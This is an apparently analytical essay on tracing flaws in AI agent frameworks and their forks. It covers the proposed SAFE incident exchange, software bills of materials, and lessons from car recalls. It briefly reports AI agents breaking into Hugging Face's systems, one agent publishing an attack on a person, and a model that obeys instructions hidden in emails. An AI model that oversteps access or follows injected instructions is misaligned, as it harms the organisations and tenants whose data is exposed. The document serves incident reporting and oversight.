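Having the records in one place also let OpenAI decide what to release. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* warns that what the public learns depends on voluntary disclosure. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents, and specific rules on which data developers must preserve. Rules for frontier developers would cover a similar break-in by OpenAI's agents, but not one by an agent running on a hobbyist's server.

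### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for companies to share reports about agents with each other. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft, which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write. In early September the alliance's website still presented the draft as an open request for comments.

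Members would report cases in which an AI system gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. The draft sets these time limits:

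| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not remove the duty to report. The attack on Shambaugh probably would not qualify, because the agent used its own accounts to publish an opinion and did not break into anything. The agent's operator was also an anonymous individual with no reason to join an industry exchange.

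The most promising part of the draft for tracing software is its plan to review the whole system after an incident, including models, tools, runtime environments and supply chain dependencies. Such a review could find that the fault came from an upstream project and affects its forks. But the evidence list that Axios describes doesn't mention versions. SAFE should require the framework's commit, the model's dated name and a hash of the instructions in the first report, since an operator may update all three during the 30 days before the preliminary findings.

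Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the agent framework to an aircraft's flight recorder because it monitors everything the agent does. The comparison is useful, but a framework's operator can edit its software and delete its records by closing a server account, while an airline can't do either with a flight recorder. The records would be more reliable if a copy went to storage that neither the agent nor its operator could alter.

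Sending copies elsewhere raises a privacy problem, because the logs of the letting agency's agent in Leeds would include tenants' emails and bank details. Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports contain redacted logs, and that developers keep the full versions, with anonymised user identifiers, for investigators who need them. Redaction takes work and can remove the sentence that caused the incident, but it doesn't have to remove the name or version of any software.

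Companies also worry that the records could be used against them. SAFE is modelled on an aviation scheme in which pilots and others report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), from a company newsletter, points out that NASA's scheme removes the reporter's identity and that the aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. SAFE offers no such protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* argues that a lawyer suing the company could demand the logs that SAFE had asked it to preserve.

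Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from prospective members. But companies can easily support a reporting scheme before they have anything embarrassing to report, and Nvidia is one of this scheme's sponsors. GovAI's suggestion of trying out legal protection for early, candid reports seems a more convincing answer, although protection that is too broad could leave victims without evidence.

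SAFE could also remove the reporting company's name while keeping the software's. This works for OpenClaw, which has a huge number of users. It would not work for a fork with a single customer, because the fork's name would identify the company. In that case, SAFE could publish the upstream project's name and give the fork's name only to the people who maintain it.

Cost is a serious objection to keeping complete logs, especially for small operators. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for a limited period by default, and longer for agents that handle money or other risky tasks. An operator who can't afford this could still keep a tiny file with one line for each change of framework, model or instructions. Such a file would have resolved most of the open questions about MJ Rathbun's software.

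Under-reporting is harder to solve. The Agent Incident Registry cautions that its counts reflect who publishes incidents rather than who suffers them. Even a diligent reporter may not reach the right people. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that organisations collect different information and that a report to one developer does not inform others. Reports that do arrive may still lack the key detail, as medical reports often lack a lot number.

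SAFE would take over part of the reporter's job by notifying affected organisations itself. It might also publish reusable tests and detection rules, which could help people outside the alliance. For example, the maintainers of a fork could run a test even if they weren't on SAFE's contact list. Direct notices are harder because SAFE would need to know which organisations run the affected framework, including those that run it inside another product under a different name.

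## A bill of materials for a forked agent

A company that receives a warning about an agent framework has to find out whether it runs that framework, perhaps inside a product with another name. A software bill of materials (SBOM) can help because it lists a product's components. Two voluntary guidance documents from 2026 recommend what an SBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published one for AI systems in May. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* followed on 29 July and covers all software. The two documents differ in how they treat forks.

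### One agent before and after a fork

In this example, agent A is release 2.3.1 of the invented framework Marlpit, and agent B is Dunnock, a fork of it to which the consultant in Porto added invoice handling. The consultant has now published Dunnock as an npm package and replaced Marlpit's default model, Larch 4, with Hazel 1. Anyone can download Larch 4's weights. Another company made Hazel 1 by training Larch 4 further and offers it only as a hosted service.

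| Element | Agent A: Marlpit | Agent B: Dunnock |
|---|---|---|
| System name | Marlpit | Dunnock |
| Alternate names | None | None |
| System producer | Marlpit project | Consultant in Porto |
| System version | 2.3.1 | 1.0.0 |
| Identifiers | pkg:npm/marlpit@2.3.1, commit 7c41e9a | pkg:npm/dunnock@1.0.0, commit b80d25f |
| Derived from | None | Marlpit 2.3.1, commit 7c41e9a |
| Components | Email reader, Larch 4 | Email reader, invoice reader, Hazel 1 |
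| Model version | larch-4, 2 March 2026 | hazel-1, 15 June 2026 |
| Model producer | Larch's developer | Hazel's developer, Larch's developer |
| Model hash | 91ac… (SHA-256) | Unknown |
| Model lineage | None | Larch 4, trained further |

All of these rows except the one for identifiers come from the G7 list, which has 50 elements in seven groups. The G7 list includes an identifier for each model but not for the system as a whole. It is meant to supplement the general SBOM elements, and CISA's document covers the system identifier. CISA asks for at least one common identifier, such as a package URL or a CPE name, and also allows commit hashes.

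Dunnock came from Marlpit but has no alternate names, because an alternate name is another name for the same product. If the consultant entered "Marlpit" as an alternate name, a scanner might apply Marlpit's version ranges to Dunnock. A flaw fixed in Marlpit 2.3.2 would then appear to affect every Dunnock release with a lower version number, including any that already had the fix.

The hash of Hazel 1 is listed as "unknown" because the consultant has never had the model's files. The G7 group recommends stating this openly. It also allows a model to have several producers listed, including the companies that originally trained it and later fine-tuned it, so the producer row gives a second clue to Hazel 1's ancestry.

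### Derivation and inclusion

The G7 list's *dependency relationship* can have two meanings. One is that a product includes a component, as Dunnock includes its invoice reader. The other is that a product is largely derived from another, as Dunnock is from Marlpit. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group explains that this allows an SBOM to "explicitly document backported or forked software". (To backport a fix is to copy it into an older or separate version.)

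Two months later, CISA and its partners defined the same relationship more narrowly, as one component being necessary for another to operate. This definition covers inclusion but not descent. A footnote offers a workaround. It describes the expected practice as making an internal fork of the other project, naming it and importing it. If a developer has pasted in the code instead, the SBOM's author may list that code as though it were a local fork. Dunnock's SBOM would then have a component called something like "Marlpit, local fork".

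This works almost as well as a record of descent for finding old flaws, since anyone who searches the SBOM for Marlpit will find it. It also uses the inclusion links that SBOM tools already handle. But it is awkward when the whole product is a fork, because most of Dunnock would be listed as a component of Dunnock. The advice is also optional and easy to miss.

The footnote doesn't specify who produced the local fork. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component and, where a package registry's conventions don't settle this, recommends naming either the original project or the organisation that maintains the component. For borrowed Marlpit code, that means either the Marlpit project or the consultant. If the consultant is listed, a scanner that compares producers as well as names could miss the match. The G7 wording avoids this problem by keeping Marlpit and Dunnock as separate but linked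 products.

### Ancestry in CycloneDX and SPDX

The guidance documents don't define a file format. Most SBOMs use CycloneDX or SPDX, and both formats can record descent. CycloneDX has done this since version 1.1, released in March 2019, through a set of fields called *pedigree*. SPDX uses named relationships between two items. The table shows where each format could store some facts about Dunnock.

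| Fact | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| It came from Marlpit 2.3.1 | ancestors | descendantOf |
| Somebody later forked it | descendants | ancestorOf |
| It closely resembles another agent | variants | hasVariant |
| It has a fix copied from Marlpit | patches | patchedBy |
| A settings file controls it | configuration, as a component | configures |

CycloneDX's *Pedigree* gives the example of a modified library with two patches, one of them a backport whose "resolves" entry names the vulnerability it repairs, CVE-2019-9997. Such an entry would have saved Lefeuvre and colleagues much of their work on copied fixes. The "variants" field is for cases where nobody knows which product came first. MetaCPAN, which documents a software library for the format, describes two components with nearly identical code that might share an ancestor, or one might derive from the other. Roo Code and Ridvay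 Code, the two coding agents with almost the same vulnerability description, could be listed as variants if their code turned out to match.

According to SPDX's *RelationshipType*, the name of a relationship should complete a sentence. For example, "Dunnock is a descendant of Marlpit" becomes an entry from Dunnock to Marlpit with the type descendantOf. The same type can link Hazel 1 to Larch 4. The type trainedOn is for training data.

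According to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, a pedigree lets a reader view the chain "from the beginning, the end, or anywhere in the middle". In practice, the consultant knows about Marlpit, but Marlpit's maintainers may not know about Dunnock and so cannot list it as a descendant. To trace Marlpit to its forks, someone has to collect the forks' SBOMs and search them for Marlpit's name.

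A release candidate for SPDX 3.1 raised the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and added a profile for services, which covers deployment configuration (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). Security for AI agents was still on the roadmap. The SPDX project warned that some features might change before the final version.

### A standard record for a rename

OpenClaw's users needed a dated, machine-readable record that clawdbot had become openclaw. Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration (CLE) specification* (2025) now provides a standard for such records. It defines events in a product's life, including "componentRenamed", which must include the product's new identifiers, the date the change takes effect and the date of publication. The event can also link to supporting documents.

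OpenClaw's maintainers could add such an event, dated 29 January 2026, to the history of pkg:npm/clawdbot, with pkg:npm/openclaw as the new identifier. A scanner could then read when one name replaced the other, which Gamblin's list of six search terms doesn't show. Harband and Roguski (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* that the format is light enough for a single maintainer to publish such a notice quickly.

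The standard also lets a file list several identifiers for one product, but only if they all refer to exactly the same bits distributed in different ways. The packages clawdbot 2026.1.24 and openclaw 2026.1.29 contain different code, so a maintainer should connect them with the rename event.

Version 1.0.0 of the standard does not cover forks, changes of ownership, claims by third parties, or products that have become compromised or unsafe. Ecma International lists all four as future uses. So the consultant in Porto cannot use it to record that Dunnock came from Marlpit, and a volunteer such as Gamblin may have no standard way to publish a rename when the maintainers have neglected to. The standard's "withdrawn" event cancels an earlier entry in the list, not a product. The closest event to a product withdrawal is "endOfDistribution".

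### Three searches

Three invented businesses run these agents, and each has the SBOM that came with its software. The letting agency in Leeds runs Marlpit 2.3.1 with Larch 4. A bakery in Braga runs Dunnock 1.0.0 with Hazel 1, as supplied. A dental clinic in Ghent also runs Dunnock 1.0.0, but the clinic found Hazel 1 too slow and changed one setting so that Dunnock calls Larch 4 instead.

| Problem | Deployments at risk | Found with full SBOMs | Found if one field is missing |
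|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Marlpit before the fork | Leeds, Braga, Ghent | Leeds, Braga, Ghent | Leeds, if Dunnock's ancestor is missing |
| Flaw added by Dunnock | Braga, Ghent | Braga, Ghent | None, if Dunnock's identifier is missing |
| Fault in Larch 4 | Leeds, Ghent, perhaps Braga | Leeds, with Braga and Ghent as possible cases | Leeds, if Hazel 1's lineage is missing |

The first flaw affects the email reader in Marlpit versions 2.1.0 through 2.3.1. The advisory lists only pkg:npm/marlpit, so an ordinary scanner finds the Leeds deployment but misses the other two. A scanner that follows the "derived from" entry for Dunnock can match the ancestor, Marlpit 2.3.1, to the affected range. The entry needs the version or commit for this to work. If Marlpit had introduced the flaw in version 2.4.0, after the fork, Dunnock would not have inherited it, but a scanner with only the ancestor's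 name could not rule Dunnock out.

The second flaw is in the invoice reader that the consultant wrote. Searching for pkg:npm/dunnock finds Braga and Ghent and correctly leaves out Leeds. The scanner must not follow the ancestor link this time, because a flaw passes from a product to its descendants, not to its ancestors. The search fails if the consultant copied Marlpit's SBOM along with its code and never updated it. Both Dunnock deployments would then appear to run marlpit 2.3.1, and nobody would receive the warning about Dunnock.

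The third problem is that Larch 4 often follows instructions hidden in emails. A search for its identifier finds Leeds and, through Hazel 1's lineage entry, both Dunnock deployments as possible cases. Braga needs a test, because the additional training may have removed the fault. Ghent is certainly exposed, since it runs Larch 4 itself, but its SBOM still lists the model that Dunnock came with. The search finds Ghent only because the clinic switched to an ancestor of that model. If it had switched to an unrelated model with a fault of its own, no field in Dunnock's SBOM would have led a search to Ghent.

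Lineage may also be the hardest of these fields to obtain. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, point out that many developers of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, and that merging or extensive retraining can make a model's ancestry hard to describe precisely. They want suppliers to record the gap as a "known unknown" rather than drop the field. CISA also asks authors to distinguish facts they don't know from facts they are withholding. If Hazel 1's lineage entry were "withheld", the bakery could at least ask its supplier about Larch 4. With such an entry, Cursor's customers would have known to ask about Composer 2's lineage on the day it launched.

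Friedman and Leiserson argue more broadly that the G7 list cannot serve as a baseline because none of it is mandatory, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. That seems right for the list as a whole, but the three searches depend mostly on names, versions, identifiers and ancestors. Friedman and Leiserson's own, shorter proposal includes these for models, and they would combine it with a full SBOM for the software.

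### VEX statements

The first search flagged Dunnock because of where its code came from. The consultant may since have copied Marlpit's fix or removed the email reader. A *VEX* (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement gives the status of one known vulnerability in one product. In SPDX, the status can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

For Dunnock, the consultant might publish "under investigation" on the day of Marlpit's advisory, "affects 1.0.0" two days later, and "fixed in 1.0.1" the following week. The bakery's scanner could combine these statements with its SBOM and show whether the bakery needs to act. CISA notes that such statements also save work when a trusted source has established that a potential risk is not real.

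The consultant can publish a VEX statement about Dunnock even if the CVE record lists only Marlpit. But someone has to write that statement separately, because Marlpit's statement that version 2.3.2 fixes the flaw doesn't show whether Dunnock 1.0.0 is affected.

VEX is less suited to the fault in Larch 4. A VEX statement refers to a listed vulnerability, and a model's tendency to obey strangers may not have a CVE identifier.

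### How accurate the tools are

Most people use tools to generate SBOMs, because a product can have hundreds of components. Recent tests suggest that these tools are less reliable than CISA believes. In its summary of changes since 2021, CISA states that data quality has improved enough that recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. It compared each SBOM with the project's *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every package in an installation. The table gives the average share of those packages that each tool listed.

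| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% to 99.91% | 99.34% to 100% |

The JavaScript column matters more for agents such as OpenClaw, which users install from npm. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A company that trusted an empty SBOM would conclude that no vulnerability could affect the product.

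Tool errors do not explain all the low figures. Prado and colleagues counted every package in the lockfile, including those that only the project's developers need, and the tools make different assumptions about which packages belong in an SBOM. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Syft and Trivy matched its reference list completely when they had lockfiles. The two studies probably use different definitions of a complete list. A buyer may still receive very different SBOMs for the same product depending on which tool the supplier uses.

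Other comparisons found similar disagreements. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found only 32.83% consistency in package detection between two tools that each did well against a reference list of Python packages. A longer list isn't necessarily better. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's in Python and Java projects, but Microsoft's had better precision and recall for both languages.

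*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* also reports poor accuracy in the supplier field. This is a problem for forks, because the supplier may be the only difference between two packages with the same name. CISA has replaced "supplier" with "producer" because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as a supplier, and it expects some ambiguity to remain.

These figures are about the package details that tools report, such as names and versions. Ancestry is harder to report because Dunnock's entry in a lockfile gives its name and version but not the project it came from. A tool that relies on lockfiles will therefore produce an SBOM that doesn't mention Marlpit. The consultant would have to add Marlpit by hand or use a tool that also reads the Git history.

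Inventories of AI models are also limited by what publishers document. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, and used an open-source generator to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials. Every file had the required fields, which a program can fill in automatically. Fields that depend on the publisher's documentation, such as limitations, safety risks and meaningful descriptions, were often weak or missing.

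The G7 list puts lineage in the model's description, so it depends on the same kind of documentation. Erfan and colleagues measured whether information was present, not whether it was true. They covered only models with a page on Hugging Face, so their sample would not have included a hosted model like Hazel 1.

### Hosted models, settings and customers

An accurate SBOM can go out of date even if nobody changes the product. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version or update. This works for Dunnock's code, which changes only when the consultant publishes a release, but Hazel 1's developer can replace the model at any time without telling the consultant. The G7 list includes the date of the system's latest update and counts model updates as updates, but the consultant can't record a change that nobody has announced.

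CISA recognises a similar problem with cloud software, which can change so often that a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both suppliers and customers. It suggests letting customers' software fetch SBOM snapshots automatically. This could work for Hazel 1 if its developer published a dated version name with every change. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies with higher-risk uses to consider whether their contracts require suppliers to update AI SBOMs when a model changes. After an incident, though, the operator's log of which model answered each request is better evidence than an SBOM from the month before.

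A second objection is that SBOMs leave out the settings and tools that make an agent dangerous. In Leeds, the agent could read outside mail and send files without a person's approval. CISA's document allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, although it may include configuration files that matter for security. The G7 list covers tools better, with elements for the tools an AI system uses, the external services it connects to and its security controls, which could include an approval step. But it has no separate element for an agent's standing instructions, and the group considered but rejected one for autonomy, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways.

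The file formats can record more than the minimum lists require. CycloneDX can list configurations and models as components and describe each external service that the software may call, including its address and the data that flows to it. An operator could therefore make an SBOM of the deployment, separate from the one that came with the product. The clinic in Ghent would list Larch 4 in its own SBOM, and the third search would find it directly.

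Such a file would still describe only the deployment's fixed parts. Friedman and Leiserson point out that agents may be created for one task, connect to outside tools through protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, and disappear when they finish. An SBOM could show that Dunnock can use outside tools, but you would need a log to find out which one it used on a given day.

The third objection, that an SBOM lists a product's components and not its customers, is true, and no additional field would change that. An SBOM helps people who already have the product check it themselves. CISA suggests supplying the SBOM with the installation or posting it at a web address for that version, and either would let the bakery in Braga compare its copy of Dunnock with each new advisory. Friedman and Leiserson also suggest that contracts or regulations could require suppliers to know what is in their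 products and answer questions about particular components, even if they never publish an SBOM.

Both approaches depend on the customer to start the check. If the bakery never runs a scanner and never asks, the consultant would have to contact it, which would require a list of who runs Dunnock. The SBOM doesn't contain that list.

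## Vehicle recalls: the GM ignition switch and Takata airbags

The consultant in Porto has no list of the businesses that run Dunnock. US carmakers can get something close to a list of their cars' owners, because every state registers vehicles. Federal law requires them to tell those owners about safety defects and to repair the cars for free. Even so, about a third of recalled vehicles are still unrepaired more than a year later.

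### From a defect to a completed repair

Once a carmaker determines that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2015) settlement with General Motors (GM). The industry commonly calls this report a "recall," whatever form the repair takes.

General Motors (2014) filed a typical report in March 2014. It covers 748,024 Chevrolet, Pontiac and Saturn cars and gives the number of cars and the first and last build dates for each model year. The entry for the 2007 Saturn Sky covers 15,547 cars built between 6 December 2005 and 14 June 2007. The report also names the supplier of the faulty part, describes the danger and the repair, and includes a history of how GM reached its decision.

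The carmaker then has to turn these ranges into a list of individual cars. The manufacturer gives each car a *vehicle identification number* (VIN), a 17-character code that stays the same when the car gets a new owner or new number plates. Factory records link the VIN to a model and a build date, and state registration records link it to the current owner's name and address. Most carmakers buy the registration data from companies that collect it from the states, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

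Within 60 days of reporting the defect, the carmaker must send each registered owner a first-class letter, even if it has no replacement parts yet. Dealers repair the cars for free, and the carmaker reports every quarter how many they have repaired. NHTSA considers a recall mature after five of these reports. Vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 had a weighted average completion rate of 65.8% at maturity.

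Carmakers give NHTSA only one completion rate per recall, even if the recall covers several models and years. NHTSA says this makes it hard to see which groups of vehicles are falling behind. A recall of Marlpit would have the same problem if Marlpit's maintainers reported one figure for the original and all its forks.

### A new ignition switch with the old part number

In some of GM's small cars from the 2000s, a bump from the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to an airbag's failure to inflate. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported that the switch had been linked to at least 124 deaths.

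GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of "run". McSwain Engineering (2014) measured 9.24 for a switch from a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt and 17.57 for a newer replacement part.

The newer part was stronger because in April 2006 the GM engineer responsible for the switch had approved a longer plunger and a different spring, but he did not change the part number. GM confirmed this in its report to NHTSA and again in the statement of facts it accepted in 2015. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led GM's internal inquiry, which interviewed more than 230 witnesses. He told the US Senate that keeping the old number had concealed the change and led to "years of confusion among investigators" (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

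The airbag failures confused investigators because they were concentrated in Cobalts from the 2005 to 2007 model years, yet later Cobalts apparently had the same switch. Nobody could tell the old and new switches apart without opening them. In 2012 GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They bought fishing scales to measure the force needed to turn it. In May they returned with better instruments and examined 44 vehicles. In most of those from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned with less force than the specification required, but the readings rose partway through the 2007 model year.

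When an investigator asked about changes to the switch, the engineer said there had been none that mattered. GM's staff looked for other explanations, including a new anti-theft system, and ran two more studies, which were inconclusive.

A lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash in Georgia found that the switch had changed. In April 2013 he showed the engineer x-ray photographs of an early switch and a later one, whose plungers had different lengths. The supplier's records confirmed the change in October, and GM announced the recall on 7 February 2014. GM still did not know exactly when it had started using the new switch. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a set of internal slides, lists the date as "unknown" and gives the unchanged part number as the reason.

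*How one rogue employee can upend a whole company* (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014) says that the unchanged part number delayed the investigation by seven years, which probably gives it too much of the blame. In 2005 GM's engineers did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they treated the problem as an inconvenience. By the spring of 2012 they knew that the older cars had weak switches and that a weak switch could disable an airbag. GM could have recalled those cars without knowing why the newer ones were better. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM reported the defect about 20 months after the five-day limit.

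GM's files did contain a March 2007 note, from an inquiry into a different problem, recording that the engineer had increased the switch's turning force. But the people investigating the airbags did not find it. A new part number would have given them a reason to look for such a note.

GM also made an earlier warning hard to find. Its 2005 bulletin to dealers described the ignition problem but left out the word "stall", which customers would naturally use. A manager had kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would miss the bulletin, much as someone who searches for "Moltbot" misses one of OpenClaw's vulnerability records.

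### The same mistake with an agent

Suppose Marlpit's maintainers find that release 2.3.1 treats text in emails as instructions from the user. They correct the code and replace the download, but keep the version number. New users are safe, and reports of stolen data gradually decline. The letting agency in Leeds still has the faulty code, but its inventory lists "Marlpit 2.3.1", the same entry that appears in the corrected version's inventory. An advisory for 2.3.1 would alarm people who already have the fix, while an advisory for earlier versions would not cover the agency.

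Like GM's change, this one is an improvement. But a silent repair can harm an investigation as much as a silently introduced fault, because it removes the evidence from new copies while the old ones stay in use. Any change to the code therefore needs a new version number and a record of when people began to receive it.

Downloaded software is easier to investigate than a sealed switch. Investigators can compare the hashes of two copies of Marlpit in seconds and see that the contents differ. A model on somebody else's server is more like the switch, because the customer cannot inspect it.

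A rule about version numbers also works only if people follow it. GM already expected engineers to change the part number in such cases. After the inquiry, Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, called what happened "not an acceptable process", according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*. Another executive said the inquiry had not looked at other part-number changes, so GM could not be certain this was the only case. Package registries and build tools can enforce the rule by refusing to publish different code under an existing version number.

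### Cars and spare parts the first recall missed

GM's first recall covered only the Chevrolet Cobalt and Pontiac G5, though the Saturn Ion and three other models had the same switch. GM left those four out partly because it had confirmed few cases in them. But the Ion's crash recorder stopped saving data when the car lost power, so it could not show whether the key had moved. Two people had died in Ions in 2004 after airbags failed to inflate. GM added the four models on 25 February, after criticism in the press.

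Incident records for agents could mislead investigators in the same way. If Marlpit keeps detailed logs and Dunnock keeps none, nearly all the confirmed cases will involve Marlpit, even if both agents have the flaw. A shared component is a good reason to check Dunnock before anyone reports harm from it.

Spare parts caused the next expansion of the recall. GM and its suppliers had sold about 95,000 faulty switches to dealers and wholesalers, and repair shops had put about 90,000 of them into older cars. The remaining 5,000 or so could have been in newer cars built with good switches. General Motors' *GM Moves to Secure Recalled Ignition Switches* (2014) announced that tracing these switches was not feasible and that the company would instead recall another 824,000 cars, or about 165 for each untraced switch.

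The VIN did not help here because it identifies the car, and factory records show only which parts the car had when it was new. A repair bill listing the switch's part number would not have helped much either, since the old and new switches shared that number. Dealers had to check each car's history. General Motors' recall bulletin, *Ignition Switch Replacement* (2014), describes a first letter explaining the danger to owners and a second to follow once parts were available.

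Agents change parts far more often than cars do, which is another reason for a register of agents to keep a dated list of each one's parts.

### One inflator in cars from 19 manufacturers

Takata was a Japanese supplier of airbag inflators, which fill an airbag with gas during a crash. Its inflators could explode with too much force and throw metal fragments at people in the car. By December 2019, these explosions had killed sixteen people in the United States. More than 41 million US vehicles with about 56 million defective inflators were under recall by then, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020).

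The repairs took years because so many inflators needed replacing. Claims Journal (2016) reported that dealers had replaced 12.5 million inflators by early December 2016, or 18% of the 69 million that the recalls were eventually expected to cover. In 2019, they made 7.5 million repairs. By the end of that year, 11 manufacturers reported completion rates of at least 70% for the first nine priority groups, four reported at least 80%, and one reported over 90%.

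NHTSA created these groups so that replacement parts would go to the most dangerous cars first. The chemical that produces the gas becomes less stable with age, especially in hot, humid places, so older airbags generally had priority. A single schedule covered all 19 manufacturers. Without it, a company with plenty of parts might have repaired its newer cars while another company's more dangerous ones waited.

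High repair rates are harder to reach for older cars, but still possible. Honda first recalled one 2001 Civic in 2008, but nobody completed the repair, and its inflator killed a 50-year-old woman in California in September 2016, Automotive Fleet reports. Two years later, NHTSA put the repair rate for the high-risk Hondas from 2001 to 2003 at 96%. For the 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive, the rate rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018.

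A faulty agent framework could spread in much the same way. Wang and colleagues tested five products based on OpenClaw, each from a different company, and each company would have to warn its own customers about a flaw in OpenClaw. The companies could also prioritise by risk. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send files without approval should come before one that only summarises its owner's notes, even if both have the same flaw.

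However, Takata had sold its inflators to a limited number of carmakers and could name them to NHTSA. The consultant in Porto copied Marlpit's code without buying anything from its maintainers. To make a similar list, the maintainers would need to search public repositories for forks and ask other companies to check their SBOMs.

### Reaching the owners of older cars

Recalls of cars up to three years old have a completion rate of about 87%. These cars usually still go to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing, and the dealers know who owns them. Older cars are more likely to have changed owners and to go to independent garages.

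In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year. A door-to-door trial found that nearly half of the registration information was wrong. One manufacturer estimated that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its notices. Some cars no longer exist or have left the country, and up to 30% of the cars in the Takata recalls were classed as unreachable.

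Even owners who received a letter did not always understand it. Many thought a Takata airbag might fail to inflate, when the real danger was that it could explode. Others suspected a scam or a sales pitch. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair done.

Messages from organisations that owners already dealt with seemed to work better. Repair rates were two to three times as high when state motor vehicle departments contacted owners as when only manufacturers did. About 37,000 emails from Virginia's toll-payment service led to completion rates eight to ten times higher than other methods did. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, since people with an up-to-date toll account are probably easier to reach. NHTSA also acknowledges that its field lacks a body of peer-reviewed research on what persuades owners to act.

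Requiring owners to have their cars repaired can raise completion rates further. Australia reached 99.9% completion in its Takata recall after banning the registration of unrepaired cars. NHTSA cautions that a similar rule in the United States would burden poorer households most, because they are more likely to own old cars and to have no other transport.

Simply publishing recall information achieves less. NHTSA and most manufacturers let owners look up their cars online, but only 18% of people in a 2019 survey had used NHTSA's site to do so. This suggests that the bakery in Braga might not learn about flaws in Dunnock if it had to look them up.

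### Tesla's software updates and the word "recall"

Dealers had to replace GM's switches and Takata's inflators by hand, but a manufacturer may be able to fix faulty car software over the internet. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 12 crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) reports that Tesla then changed the software without telling NHTSA or the affected owners. NHTSA responded that the law required manufacturers "to initiate a recall by notifying NHTSA".

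Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the term "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He has a point about everyday language, because the car doesn't go back to anyone. But the company has a legal duty to report the defect, however it makes the repair. A milder word than "recall" could also make owners less likely to pay attention. Astvansh and colleagues warn that the many alternative terms already in use have this effect, though they accept that manufacturers' duties may need revisiting as more products depend on software.

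In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall for Autopilot covering about two million US cars, which it repaired with a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part, so a count of completed downloads would not have shown how many cars had it turned on.

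A remote repair therefore still needs proof of completion. For an agent, that proof should include a repeat test as well as the new version number, because the Leeds agency could install a corrected Marlpit and then restore the old setting that lets the agent send files without approval.

The agency also needs a notice, because an update cannot undo a leak of bank details. Someone has to check the old logs and warn the tenants. If the repair has no public record, the consultant in Porto may never learn that Dunnock needs it too. Investigators could also later find that incidents stopped on a certain date and not know why, as happened with GM's switch.

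### Registration and update checks for agents

The table compares what a car recall relies on with what exists for Marlpit in Leeds.

| Needed for a recall | Car | Marlpit in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each unit | VIN | None |
| Contact details | State registration | None, unless the agency signed up |
| Responsible party | Manufacturer | Could be the project, the model's developer or the agency |
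| Repair | Visit to a dealer | Download and restart |
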